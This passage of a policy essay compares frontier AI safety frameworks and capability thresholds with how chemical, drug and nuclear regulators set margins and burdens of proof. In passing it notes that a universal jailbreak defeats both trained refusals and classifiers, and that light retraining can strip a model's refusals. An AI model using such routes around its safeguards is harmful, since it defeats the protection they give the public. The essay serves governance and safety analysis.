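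METR's tasks mostly involve software, and longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. The tests that developers use to apply a capability threshold go out of date as task lengths double, but a threshold stated in words, such as "significant help" to a novice who wants a biological weapon, doesn't go out of date just because of that.

### How long older regulators take

Regulators of physical hazards usually work much more slowly. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, as Congress amended it in 2016, EPA has three years to evaluate the risks of a chemical already in use, and can extend that by six months. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it normally has up to two more years to issue a final rule. EPA published its draft assessment of GenX in November 2018 and the final one in October 2021.

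| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic beats its own best index score (February to November 2025) | About 10 weeks on average |
| Task length doubles, by METR's estimate | 3.6 months |
| EU Parliament and Council may object to a new compute threshold | 3 months, extendable to 6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 goes from launch to saturation | 14 months |
| EPA evaluates one existing chemical | Up to 3.5 years by law |
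| An opioid goes from first laboratory report to international control (2023 to 2026) | About 3 years |
| EPA reviews each national drinking-water standard | At least every 6 years |
| Member states first amend the chemical weapons schedules (1997 to 2019) | 22 years |

If METR's trend continued through a three-year chemical evaluation, task length would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold. Three years is too long to rely on the trend continuing, but even at a third of the current pace, task length would grow tenfold.

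Slow assessment is less of a problem for chemicals because a chemical such as GenX does not change during the assessment. An AI assessment that took three years would describe a model that few people still used.

Older regulators can also move quickly when the law lets them act on a provisional judgement. EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical before a company makes it, although it often takes longer. The US Drug Enforcement Administration can temporarily control a drug after 30 days' notice if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. The order lasts two years while officials complete the full review. Anthropic's model releases in 2025 were about ten weeks apart on average, which is long enough for the 30-day notice but not for the 90-day review. The difficulty for AI is therefore mainly that a full study takes longer than the product lasts.

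### How the safety frameworks changed

Companies can revise their own safety frameworks faster than legislators can amend a law. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons for most of the changes. The table's last column is a judgement about how each change affected the company's obligations.

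| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided prompts more testing instead of level 3 safeguards | The ability, at that level, did not justify them | Weaker |
| October 2024 | Full reassessment after six months of post-training improvements, up from three | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests | Weaker |
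| October 2024 | New threshold for speeding up AI research | Progress could outpace evaluation | Stronger |
| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than level 3 | Stronger |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model add little risk | Weaker |
| February 2026 | The most demanding safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | One company cannot keep overall risk low by itself | Weaker |
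| April and July 2026 | Narrower definition of the AI research threshold | The earlier wording was unclear or missed the intended danger | Harder to cross |
| May 2026 | Narrower definition of the threshold for novel weapons | To match the threat more closely | Harder to cross |
| April and July 2026 | A supervising trust can request outside review of risk reports, and the company must disclose when it redacts them | Accountability and openness | Stronger |

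The February 2026 rewrite changed the most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the rewrite, the company said it could not commit to the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It kept some conditional promises. For example, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

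Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which contained that rewrite, also removed an entry on cyberattacks. Version 2.2 had listed sophisticated attacks as a possible serious risk but said that the threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present", and Anthropic never settled either one. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking ability, but no test result automatically triggers a safeguard under the policy.

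OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept cyber thresholds but define them differently. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important flaws automatically. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model's help would add expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

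OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks less often. OpenAI published its first version in December 2023 and its second in April 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. Google DeepMind published versions in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025, and the last of these added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies moved in opposite directions on closely related dangers within five months, so the evidence available at the time left room for either decision. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still treated OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version as current. Anthropic's July 2026 version was still its latest in early November.

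### What comparisons of the frameworks found

Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. A METR survey of twelve policies, which Anterola and colleagues summarise, found that nine included capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

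Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. A company that has never stated its limit can loosen it without outsiders noticing. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that outsiders need a changelog to tell a reasonable adjustment from a retreat. California's SB 53 now partly meets that need by requiring large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks.

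Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and the scoring required judgement. They also based their criteria on a risk management model that colleagues at their own organisation, SaferAI, had helped develop. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite. Still, the highest-scoring company was also the one that revised its policy most often, so frequent revision is not in itself a sign of a weak framework.

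### Learning from evidence, or loosening a threshold as it comes near

Anthropic presents its revisions as lessons from experience, writing in its version 3.0 announcement that more than two years of using the policy had taught it about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Some changes fit this account well. The company admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that it had finished one round of testing three days late, partly to improve elicitation. Allowing more time between full assessments was a reasonable response, although the length of tasks AI systems can complete now roughly triples in six months at METR's estimated rate.

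A critic could reply that the changes tend to come just when a threshold is about to matter. Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied level 3 to. In April 2026 it wrote that its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, taken at face value, covered "many models already", and it narrowed the wording the next month. It redefined its AI research threshold on 8 July 2026, and METR considers it plausible that the company had crossed even the new version by 15 July.

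Timing alone can't show whether a revision to a threshold is an honest correction. People often find faults in a threshold when a model comes close enough for the exact wording to matter, so honest corrections would cluster then too. If many existing models meet a definition meant for a rare and extreme ability, the definition probably needs correcting.

The direction of the changes is better evidence. Anthropic added two thresholds, in 2024 and 2025, and has since added duties to report and to accept review. But when it revised an existing threshold or the safeguards attached to one, it usually made the threshold harder to cross or the consequences of crossing it milder. Corrections of honest mistakes should sometimes make a threshold easier to cross or the consequences stricter.

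Developers do not always move a threshold to avoid its requirements, and some have acted against their immediate interests. Anthropic applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" for biology, although it said it lacked definitive evidence.

Anthropic's explanation for the central change of February 2026 was about competition rather than new knowledge of the hazard. The company said that if it paused while less careful competitors continued, the world might become less safe. This may be true, but it is no reason to think that a given model is less dangerous than Anthropic believed in 2023. Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. US officials had faced similar pressure when they raised export limits on computers.

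GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse. Honesty helps regulators, who can plan around a promise they know to be conditional. But because the promise is conditional, outsiders can now infer less from a published threshold about what the company will do after crossing it.

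### A threshold on the pace of progress

If capabilities outgrow any fixed level, a developer could set a threshold on how fast they grow. This suits the danger that AI systems that automate AI research could speed up the development of their successors, leaving less time to prepare for every other risk. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, where automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. OpenAI's is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

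The two are closer than they look. A year at twice the normal rate produces two years of progress, or 12 extra months. Three months at five times the normal rate produce 15 months of progress, also 12 extra months. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum threshold, which a developer crosses when

(rise in index score ÷ years taken) ÷ baseline rate ≥ 5

over at least three months. They tried it on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145:

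(161 − 145) ÷ (134 ÷ 365) ≈ 43.6 points a year

The baseline is the rise between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 16.4 points a year. The ratio to this baseline is 2.7, so Mythos did not cross the proposed threshold. It did exceed the factor of two in Anthropic's threshold, but that threshold also requires a judgement about the cause.

This method uses only differences between scores, so it doesn't matter that the index has no natural zero, but errors in each score still affect the result. If the 16-point rise were really 14 or 18 points, the ratio would be 2.3 or 3.0. A company could also postpone a release to make its progress look slower, so auditors would need to see models before the public does.

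Choosing the baseline is the harder problem because the normal rate of progress can itself increase. Suppose that rate starts at 16 points a year and doubles every year.

| Year | Points gained | Compared with the previous year | Compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 128 | 2 | 8 |

If the baseline moves forward each year, the ratio never reaches five, even though progress in the fourth year is eight times as fast as in the first. Anterola and colleagues therefore want a baseline from a fixed period.

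A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, because it counts acceleration from any cause. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that models trained to reason at length improved two to three times as fast as earlier kinds. New training methods probably explain most of that. A developer measured against a baseline from before those models could show more than a twofold acceleration with little help from automated research. The acceleration may also be narrower than it appears, since the three measures that showed it concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers.

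Anthropic has changed its baseline for related reasons. In February 2026 it compared current progress with progress from 2018 to 2024. Since July it has also required progress at twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Growth on Epoch's index nearly doubled in 2024, so twice the later rate is nearly four times the earlier one. Someone also has to decide when AI's help became significant, because if the baseline includes months when AI was already speeding up the work, the company will cross the threshold too late.

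The July version excludes another case, in which AI tools keep the rate of progress steady when it would otherwise have halved. AI has then doubled the rate relative to that alternative, but the trend shows no break. Anthropic excluded this case because a steady trend might continue. The company added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### A threshold met by expectation

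Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, used the revised definition of the threshold. In the public version, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the unredacted version, the company thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

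METR also made its own estimate, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 and more than half of the acceleration probably due to AI. Anthropic's threshold falls well inside that interval. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the same report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). But most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed it in July.

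Part of the disagreement is about what caused the recent speed-up. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that some of it came from progress being easier to make, for example through reinforcement learning, and some from extra AI labour. Only the speed-up from AI labour counts towards Anthropic's threshold. Anterola and colleagues suggest that faster progress may deserve a response whatever its cause, because it leaves defenders less time to prepare. This approach would avoid the dispute over causes, but it would also trigger safeguards when progress sped up only because a company bought more chips.

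On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the declaration from the company's filings for its planned share sale. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this judgment uncertain.

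Acting on expectations addresses a defect in benchmarks, which show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously recognised an acceleration only afterwards, and Anterola and colleagues accept that their own threshold is also backward-looking. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a score. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. Zinner notes that Anthropic also left out of its filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, and when.

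## Safety margins: what carries over and what has to change

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automating AI research, though it had not established that any existing model had crossed that threshold. Regulators in older fields also often act before the evidence is complete, using a safety margin to set a limit while they are still unsure where harm begins or how accurate their calculations are.

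### Why dividing by ten works for chemicals

In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing the harmless dose in animals by 100. The figure was largely a judgement at the time. Researchers later compared how different species, and different people, respond to the same chemicals. The World Health Organization now treats the 100 as two factors of 10, one for differences between species and one for differences between people, and splits each into parts that toxicologists can check separately.

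The factor for differences between species is 4 × 2.5. The 4 covers how long a chemical stays in the body, and the 2.5 covers how sensitive the organs are to it. Body size explains much of the 4. Large animals clear most chemicals more slowly for their weight, and the difference grows roughly with the fourth root of body weight. For a 70 kg person and a 0.25 kg rat, that gives

(70 ÷ 0.25)^(1/4) ≈ 4.1

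The factor for differences between people covers the same two things, with about 3.2 for each.

Toxicologists use these numbers as defaults until someone produces better evidence. If a manufacturer shows that people clear its chemical as quickly as rats do, the 4 becomes 1 and the total divisor falls from 100 to 25. For a chemical whose harmless dose in rats is 5 mg per kg a day, the limit for people would rise from 0.05 to 0.2 mg per kg a day. A manufacturer without that evidence has to accept the lower limit, so it has a reason to do the research.

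Default safety margins can also be too small. Thalidomide damages human embryos at doses far below those that affect rats, and the default factor of 10 does not cover the gap. Toxicologists know this, and know that 10 is enough for most chemicals, because they have data on both species.

### Why criticality engineers want two failures

Criticality engineers know the danger point, a k-effective of 1.0, so their margin mainly covers errors in calculation. They check their software against laboratory assemblies that physicists have measured at exactly 1.0. If the software gives 0.99, it reads 0.01 too low. The engineers subtract that 0.01 from the limit, then perhaps another 0.01 for scatter in the results, and then the usual margin of 0.05, which leaves 0.93 as the highest calculated value they accept.

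They also follow the double contingency principle, under which an accident must require at least two unlikely and independent changes. If each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in a million. But if a shared cause, such as a flood, brings about the second change in a tenth of the cases where the first occurs, the chance of both rises to 1 in 10,000.

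AI developers layer their safeguards too, but a single universal jailbreak gets past both the model's trained refusals and the classifiers. The classifiers described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) are themselves language models, so they may share weaknesses with the model they guard. Identity checks and limits on how fast data can leave the company's servers work in different ways, so they are more likely to fail independently.

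Some failures also stay hidden. A former ExxonMobil engineer, writing in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, gives the example of a flat spare tyre, which a driver notices only when another tyre bursts. Similarly, if a capability test misses a dangerous ability, the model appears safe until someone finds a better way to use it. Refineries look for hidden failures by regularly testing equipment they seldom use, and developers can likewise keep testing a model after its release.

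### What to measure a margin in

A capability index has no true zero, so dividing a score by ten does not give a meaningful safety margin. Developers have to state the margin in another unit, and each unit has its own weakness.

| Unit | Example of a margin | What could use it up |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, adjusted for better methods | Act at a sixth of the level thought dangerous | A technique discovered after testing |
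| Capability index | Act 10 points below a worrying score | The next model or two |
| Elicitation effort | Test with ten times an attacker's likely budget | A method the testers did not try |
| Time | Have safeguards ready six months before the expected crossing | Progress faster than the forecast |
| Probability of harm | Act at a hundredth of the unacceptable risk | Errors in the risk estimate |

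A gap of 10 index points would close in about seven months at the 16.4 points a year that Anterola and colleagues used as a baseline. It would close in less than three months at the 43.6 points a year they calculated for the period up to Claude Mythos Preview.

The UK AI Security Institute's hacking results allow a similar calculation for elicitation effort. In its example, each doubling of the token budget added about 5.4 percentage points to a model's success rate, so a tenfold increase (3.3 doublings) would add about 18 points. If a developer tested with ten times an attacker's expected budget, a model that succeeded 12 per cent of the time for the attacker would succeed about 30 per cent of the time in the test. Acting on the higher figure would give the developer a margin against attackers who use a larger budget than expected, but not against a new tool or a better way of organising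 the work, which can improve performance more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

Probability has a true zero, so a hundredth of a risk is meaningful. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy research group IAPS, tentatively suggests setting the threshold for level 3 safeguards a hundred times lower than the one for level 4. A company that set the level 4 threshold at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would set the level 3 threshold at 1 in a million, with both risks measured before counting the effect of safeguards. But Koessler and colleagues call risk estimates "still highly unreliable" in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and an estimate that is a hundred times too low would cancel the whole margin.

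### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a developer worries about models that can complete 270-hour software tasks and adds safeguards once a model can manage 27 hours, a tenfold margin. If task length keeps doubling at a steady rate, the margin lasts

months = doubling time × log₂(size of the margin)

METR estimates that task length doubles every 3.6 months. The table also shows slower growth before 2024, when task length roughly tripled each year.

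| Margin | Doubling every 3.6 months | Tripling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 9 months | 20 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 25 months |
| 100-fold | 24 months | 50 months |

At the current rate, making the margin ten times larger adds only another year. A chemical's margin doesn't shrink like this because the chemical doesn't become more poisonous over time, although new evidence may change the estimate of a safe dose and people may be exposed to more of the chemical.

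METR's figure concerns software tasks and does not measure danger. The calculation also applies to a developer's newest model. A model already on sale keeps most of its margin, though it loses some as users get better at eliciting its capabilities. A developer that stopped releasing stronger models would therefore largely stop its margin from shrinking.

In toxicology, people can live within the limit indefinitely. An AI developer that intends to keep improving its models gets a period of notice from its margin, and should base the margin on how long its preparations take:

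margin needed = 2^(months of preparation ÷ doubling time)

In September 2023 Anthropic wrote that it was preparing its level 3 safeguards, and it first applied them 20 months later. At METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a developer that began such work only after a model triggered a warning test would need a margin of 2^(20 ÷ 3.6), or about 47-fold. Anthropic might have worked faster if it had already had a dangerous model, and other developers can now copy what it learned. But a sixfold margin would give them only nine months, so they would need to do much of the work before the warning.

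### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety margin. The company designed its tests to trigger before a model reached the capability level it worried about, and aimed for a sixfold gap in "effective compute", which is roughly the compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic promised to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

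Suppose danger starts at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests trigger an alarm at 100. A model at 99 units passes. The company keeps training and tests again at 396 units, which triggers the alarm while the model is still below the danger level by a factor of about 1.5.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) also used a sixfold buffer but aimed to test only after every sixfold increase. A model that narrowly passed at 99 units could therefore reach 594 before the next test, using up almost all of the buffer. The company also planned to test after every three months of fine-tuning, which would often have caught such a model sooner.

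How much time these gaps provided depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives an illustration in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, half from more hardware and half from better methods. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, and the 1.5-fold gap left after the alarm lasts about two months. If progress were twice as fast, as in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, both periods would halve.

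The 2023 policy also set out what would happen after an alarm. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training, check whether the test had been too cautious, and write new tests if it had. If the model was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the containment measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

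The weak point was the unit, effective compute, which Anthropic planned to track through measures such as a model's loss on test text. According to figures the company published in December 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, although the later model scored 10.5 points higher on the company's index. A test tied to that loss would not have been due between the two models, though the three-month rule would have required one.

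Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. It said that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be, and that fixed methods went out of date as research advanced. Instead, the company had to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold and estimate informally how further progress would change the result. Its July 2026 policy sets no fixed distance. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months that discusses whether it thinks it has crossed each threshold.

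Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps a safety buffer but no longer specifies its size. If progress makes the buffer too small, the company can test more often or move its alert thresholds. It can also update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Toxicologists adjust their default margins in much the same way, but a regulator reviews the manufacturer's evidence, whereas Google DeepMind assesses its own.

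The April version also added "tracked" capability levels below some of the critical ones, with safeguards proportionate to the lower risk. Having several levels makes the exact position of any one threshold less important, because a model that falls just short of the highest level is still subject to some safeguards.

### Safeguards for a model that Anthropic could not clear

By May 2025, Anthropic's safety margin took the form of a burden of proof. Its policy required stronger safeguards for a model that had reached a capability threshold, and also for one that Anthropic had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it, so an unclear result led to the same safeguards as a dangerous one.

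Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, was far enough below the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it had improved on some biology tests. Anthropic therefore decided to protect its next frontier model whether or not it could prove the need. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic still couldn't say whether it had crossed the threshold, and noted that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to it.

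The company applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, and the company was considering extending them to some of the other kinds. More than 100 security controls protected the weights, including a requirement that two people approve access and a limit on outgoing data. Weights files are very large, so the limit gives staff time to notice a theft. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same release, had not come close to the threshold and did not get these safeguards.

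Anthropic reserved the right to return Opus 4 to the weaker standard if further tests cleared it. By July 2026 it had not made such a reversal company policy, and that month it promised to maintain or improve its level 3 protections. The risk was also still uncertain in February 2026, when Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests but the results did not show that the risk was high.

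The decision left it unclear whether Anthropic's other commitments for level 3 models applied to Opus 4. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model, but it dropped that commitment in March 2025, two months before releasing Opus 4. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the change. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken the original promise, since it was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached level 3. A policy that lets a company act on the suspicion that a model has reached a level should also specify which other duties then apply. Anthropic did check that Opus 4 did not need level 4 safeguards, as its policy required.

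### Arbitrary, costly or always on

A default margin may be arbitrary. Nobody has shown that six is a better buffer than three or twenty, and a precise figure can give a false impression of knowledge. Lehman and Fitzhugh's factor of 100 was open to the same complaint in 1954, but it proved useful while researchers gathered the data to test it. That defence applies only partly to AI, because toxicologists could compare harmful doses in rats and people for many chemicals, whereas nobody can compare models' test scores with any biological attacks that followed. Still, outsiders can check whether a company kept to an arbitrary number, which they can't do with a phrase such as "sufficiently far".

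Safety margins also cost money and burden some harmless users. Anthropic expected its classifiers to block some legitimate requests and to moderately increase the computing needed for each answer. It gave vetted organisations exemptions for work such as dual-use biology. In 2026 it judged the overall cost of level 3 to the company reasonable. It did not expect the cost to stay reasonable at higher levels, and cited a RAND report which found that the strongest security standard, meant to protect against the most capable states, was "currently not possible".

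The right safety margin depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. Suppose, hypothetically, that safeguards cost $20 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the model had crossed the threshold. They are worth having if the chance that it has crossed is above 2 per cent. Withdrawing a product worth $500 million a year to prevent the same harm would require a chance above 50 per cent. A developer can therefore justify a wide margin for classifiers and monitoring but only a narrower one for withdrawal, unless the possible harm is much larger.

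A different problem arises when every new model crosses the warning threshold. This has largely happened in biology, where Anthropic can no longer use quick tests to argue that a model's risk is low. If the required safeguards are affordable, the company can keep them on for all its strongest models, as car makers fit seat belts without first estimating each driver's risk. But a threshold that every new model crosses no longer shows which models are more dangerous. Developers then need harder tests or a second, higher threshold, and the pressure to loosen the old one grows. A fair rule would let them relax a safeguard only on new evidence about the model, not because the threshold has become inconvenient.

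A company's caution also persuades few outsiders. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would convince other developers and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because its policy required them in cases of doubt, but no competitor had agreed to that policy.

### Who has to prove what

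The burden of proof can carry over from physical-hazard fields, but the safety factor of 10 cannot. Dividing by 10 requires a quantity with a true zero, data on how far the estimate is likely to be wrong, and a hazard that stays the same. The burden of proof determines who must act while the answer is unknown, which requires none of these, but someone still has to decide which harms are serious enough to justify it and what counts as a convincing answer.

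Behrens and Özcan found that companies in the nuclear and food industries already carry this burden. A nuclear operator needs a licence before it can build or run a plant. In Britain, an operator that wants to stop adding protection must also show that the cost of adding more would be out of proportion to the risk removed.

The former ExxonMobil engineer would apply the principle strictly. Mature industries do not begin an operation that could cause a catastrophe unless they can show it is safe to the required level of confidence, so the engineer thinks work towards superintelligent AI should halt. But even careful industries accept some risk. The engineer says that refineries may run for a time with a known hazard while they arrange repairs, and that NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission. No general-purpose model could be proven completely safe. A workable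 rule would require stronger evidence as the possible harm grows, and would let developers meet that requirement with safeguards as well as test results.

The European Union has moved some way towards such a rule. Under its code of practice for the most advanced models, developers should include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the margin has to allow for gaps in past evaluations and for the chance that users get around the safeguards. The code's chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu that it is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. Developers set the size of the margin themselves.

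A regulator could go further and require a standard set of safeguards until a developer showed someone outside the company that its model did not need them. A developer that wanted an exemption from the biology safeguards could pay for a large laboratory trial, much as a chemical manufacturer pays for studies to replace a default factor. The trial might well take longer than the model stayed on sale, in which case keeping the safeguards would be cheaper.

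## Review against criteria: what carries over when no single number will do

If developers must keep safeguards until they prove that a model doesn't need them, somebody has to judge the proof. Chemical weapons inspectors, drug regulators, biosafety committees and export officials already make such judgements by reviewing cases against criteria rather than relying on a single decisive number.

### Banning a purpose

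The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list chemicals for inspectors to monitor, but its ban covers far more than those chemicals. Under Article II, every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't rely on poisoning people; and law enforcement.

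Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, the treaty lists only the purposes it permits, so nobody had to foresee every harmful one. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* gives the example of chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that becomes a weapon when someone releases it to hurt people. The criterion also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has made yet.

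Holders can lie about their intentions, so the treaty adds a condition on types and quantities that inspectors can check. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's chemical weapons authority (NACWC), describes this condition as an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent test. A pesticide company that held forty times as much of an ingredient as its factory could use in a year would have to explain the excess, whatever it said about its plans.

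Member states also use criteria to write the schedules. Under the guidelines in the treaty's annex (reproduced in OPCW, 2019), they should consider whether anyone has developed or used a chemical as a weapon, and whether its potential for such use makes it a high risk to the treaty's aims. The guidelines don't set a toxicity figure above which a chemical belongs in Schedule 1.

Anthropic similarly considers an applicant's purpose when it decides who may use Mythos, the less restricted form of its strongest model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), organisations doing beneficial work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for access through two verification programmes.

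Access to the public version, Fable, still depends largely on the subject of a request, much as control under a chemical schedule depends on the name of the chemical. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August because they stopped too much harmless work, but kept blocking dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. The safeguards therefore block a toxicologist with an honest purpose as they would an attacker, unless the toxicologist gets access through a verification programme.

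A developer could also copy the condition on types and quantities by checking whether a verified customer's requests fit the work it described. A company approved for vaccine research would have to explain itself if most of its questions were about spreading a pathogen through the air. This check would catch some customers who lie about their work, but not a government laboratory that does real vaccine research alongside a secret weapons programme.

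### Eight factors and a test of similarity

US law requires officials to consider eight factors when they schedule a drug but doesn't specify how much weight to give each one. The United States Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024) lists the factors, which include the drug's pharmacology, its potential for abuse and dependence, how people have abused it, how widely and for how long they have done so, the risk to public health, and whether the drug is an immediate precursor of one already on the schedules.

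The law also divides the decision between two departments. Before starting to schedule a drug, the attorney general must ask the health secretary for a written scientific evaluation. The secretary's findings bind the attorney general on scientific and medical questions, and if the secretary advises against control, the attorney general can't impose it. Officials must then offer a hearing on the record. Anyone with an interest in the drug can petition them to add it to a schedule, move it to another or remove it.

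Congress relaxed these requirements for emergencies, accepting weaker evidence and fewer protections for a limited time so that officials could act faster. The attorney general can temporarily control a substance after 30 days' notice and needs to consider only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. Courts can't review the order, and officials can extend it into a third year only if the full process is still under way.

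Even this route needs an order for each drug. The Analogue Act of 1986 avoids that by extending control to drugs "substantially similar" to those in the two strictest schedules. The Supreme Court set out the test in *McFadden v. United States* (2015, available on FindLaw), where the government accepted that it had to prove two things. First, the drug's chemical structure was substantially similar to a listed drug's. Second, its effect on the nervous system was at least substantially similar, or the seller claimed or intended that it had such an effect. The Act applies only to drugs intended for human consumption.

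Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video shop in Virginia for $15 a gram. Some of his labels said that the product was not for human consumption or contained no analogues of certain controlled drugs. He had taken this wording from the Act to try to keep his product outside its definition.

The Act sacrifices predictability, because a seller may not learn whether a molecule is similar enough until a jury decides. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which supported McFadden, argued that appeal courts used markedly different tests of structural similarity and that scientists had no agreed test. The Supreme Court replied that the law is less vague because prosecutors must prove that the defendant either knew the drug was controlled or knew the features that made it an analogue. This requirement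 protects people who make an honest mistake, but it doesn't let a chemist know in advance which molecules are legal.

An AI regulator could write a similar rule for models that closely resemble one it has already restricted. Otherwise a company might retrain a restricted model slightly, rename it and demand a new review. Similar effects would be better evidence of resemblance than similar structure, because a little further training can remove a model's refusals while barely changing most of its weights, and two models with entirely different weights may be equally good at hacking.

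### Committees and exporters

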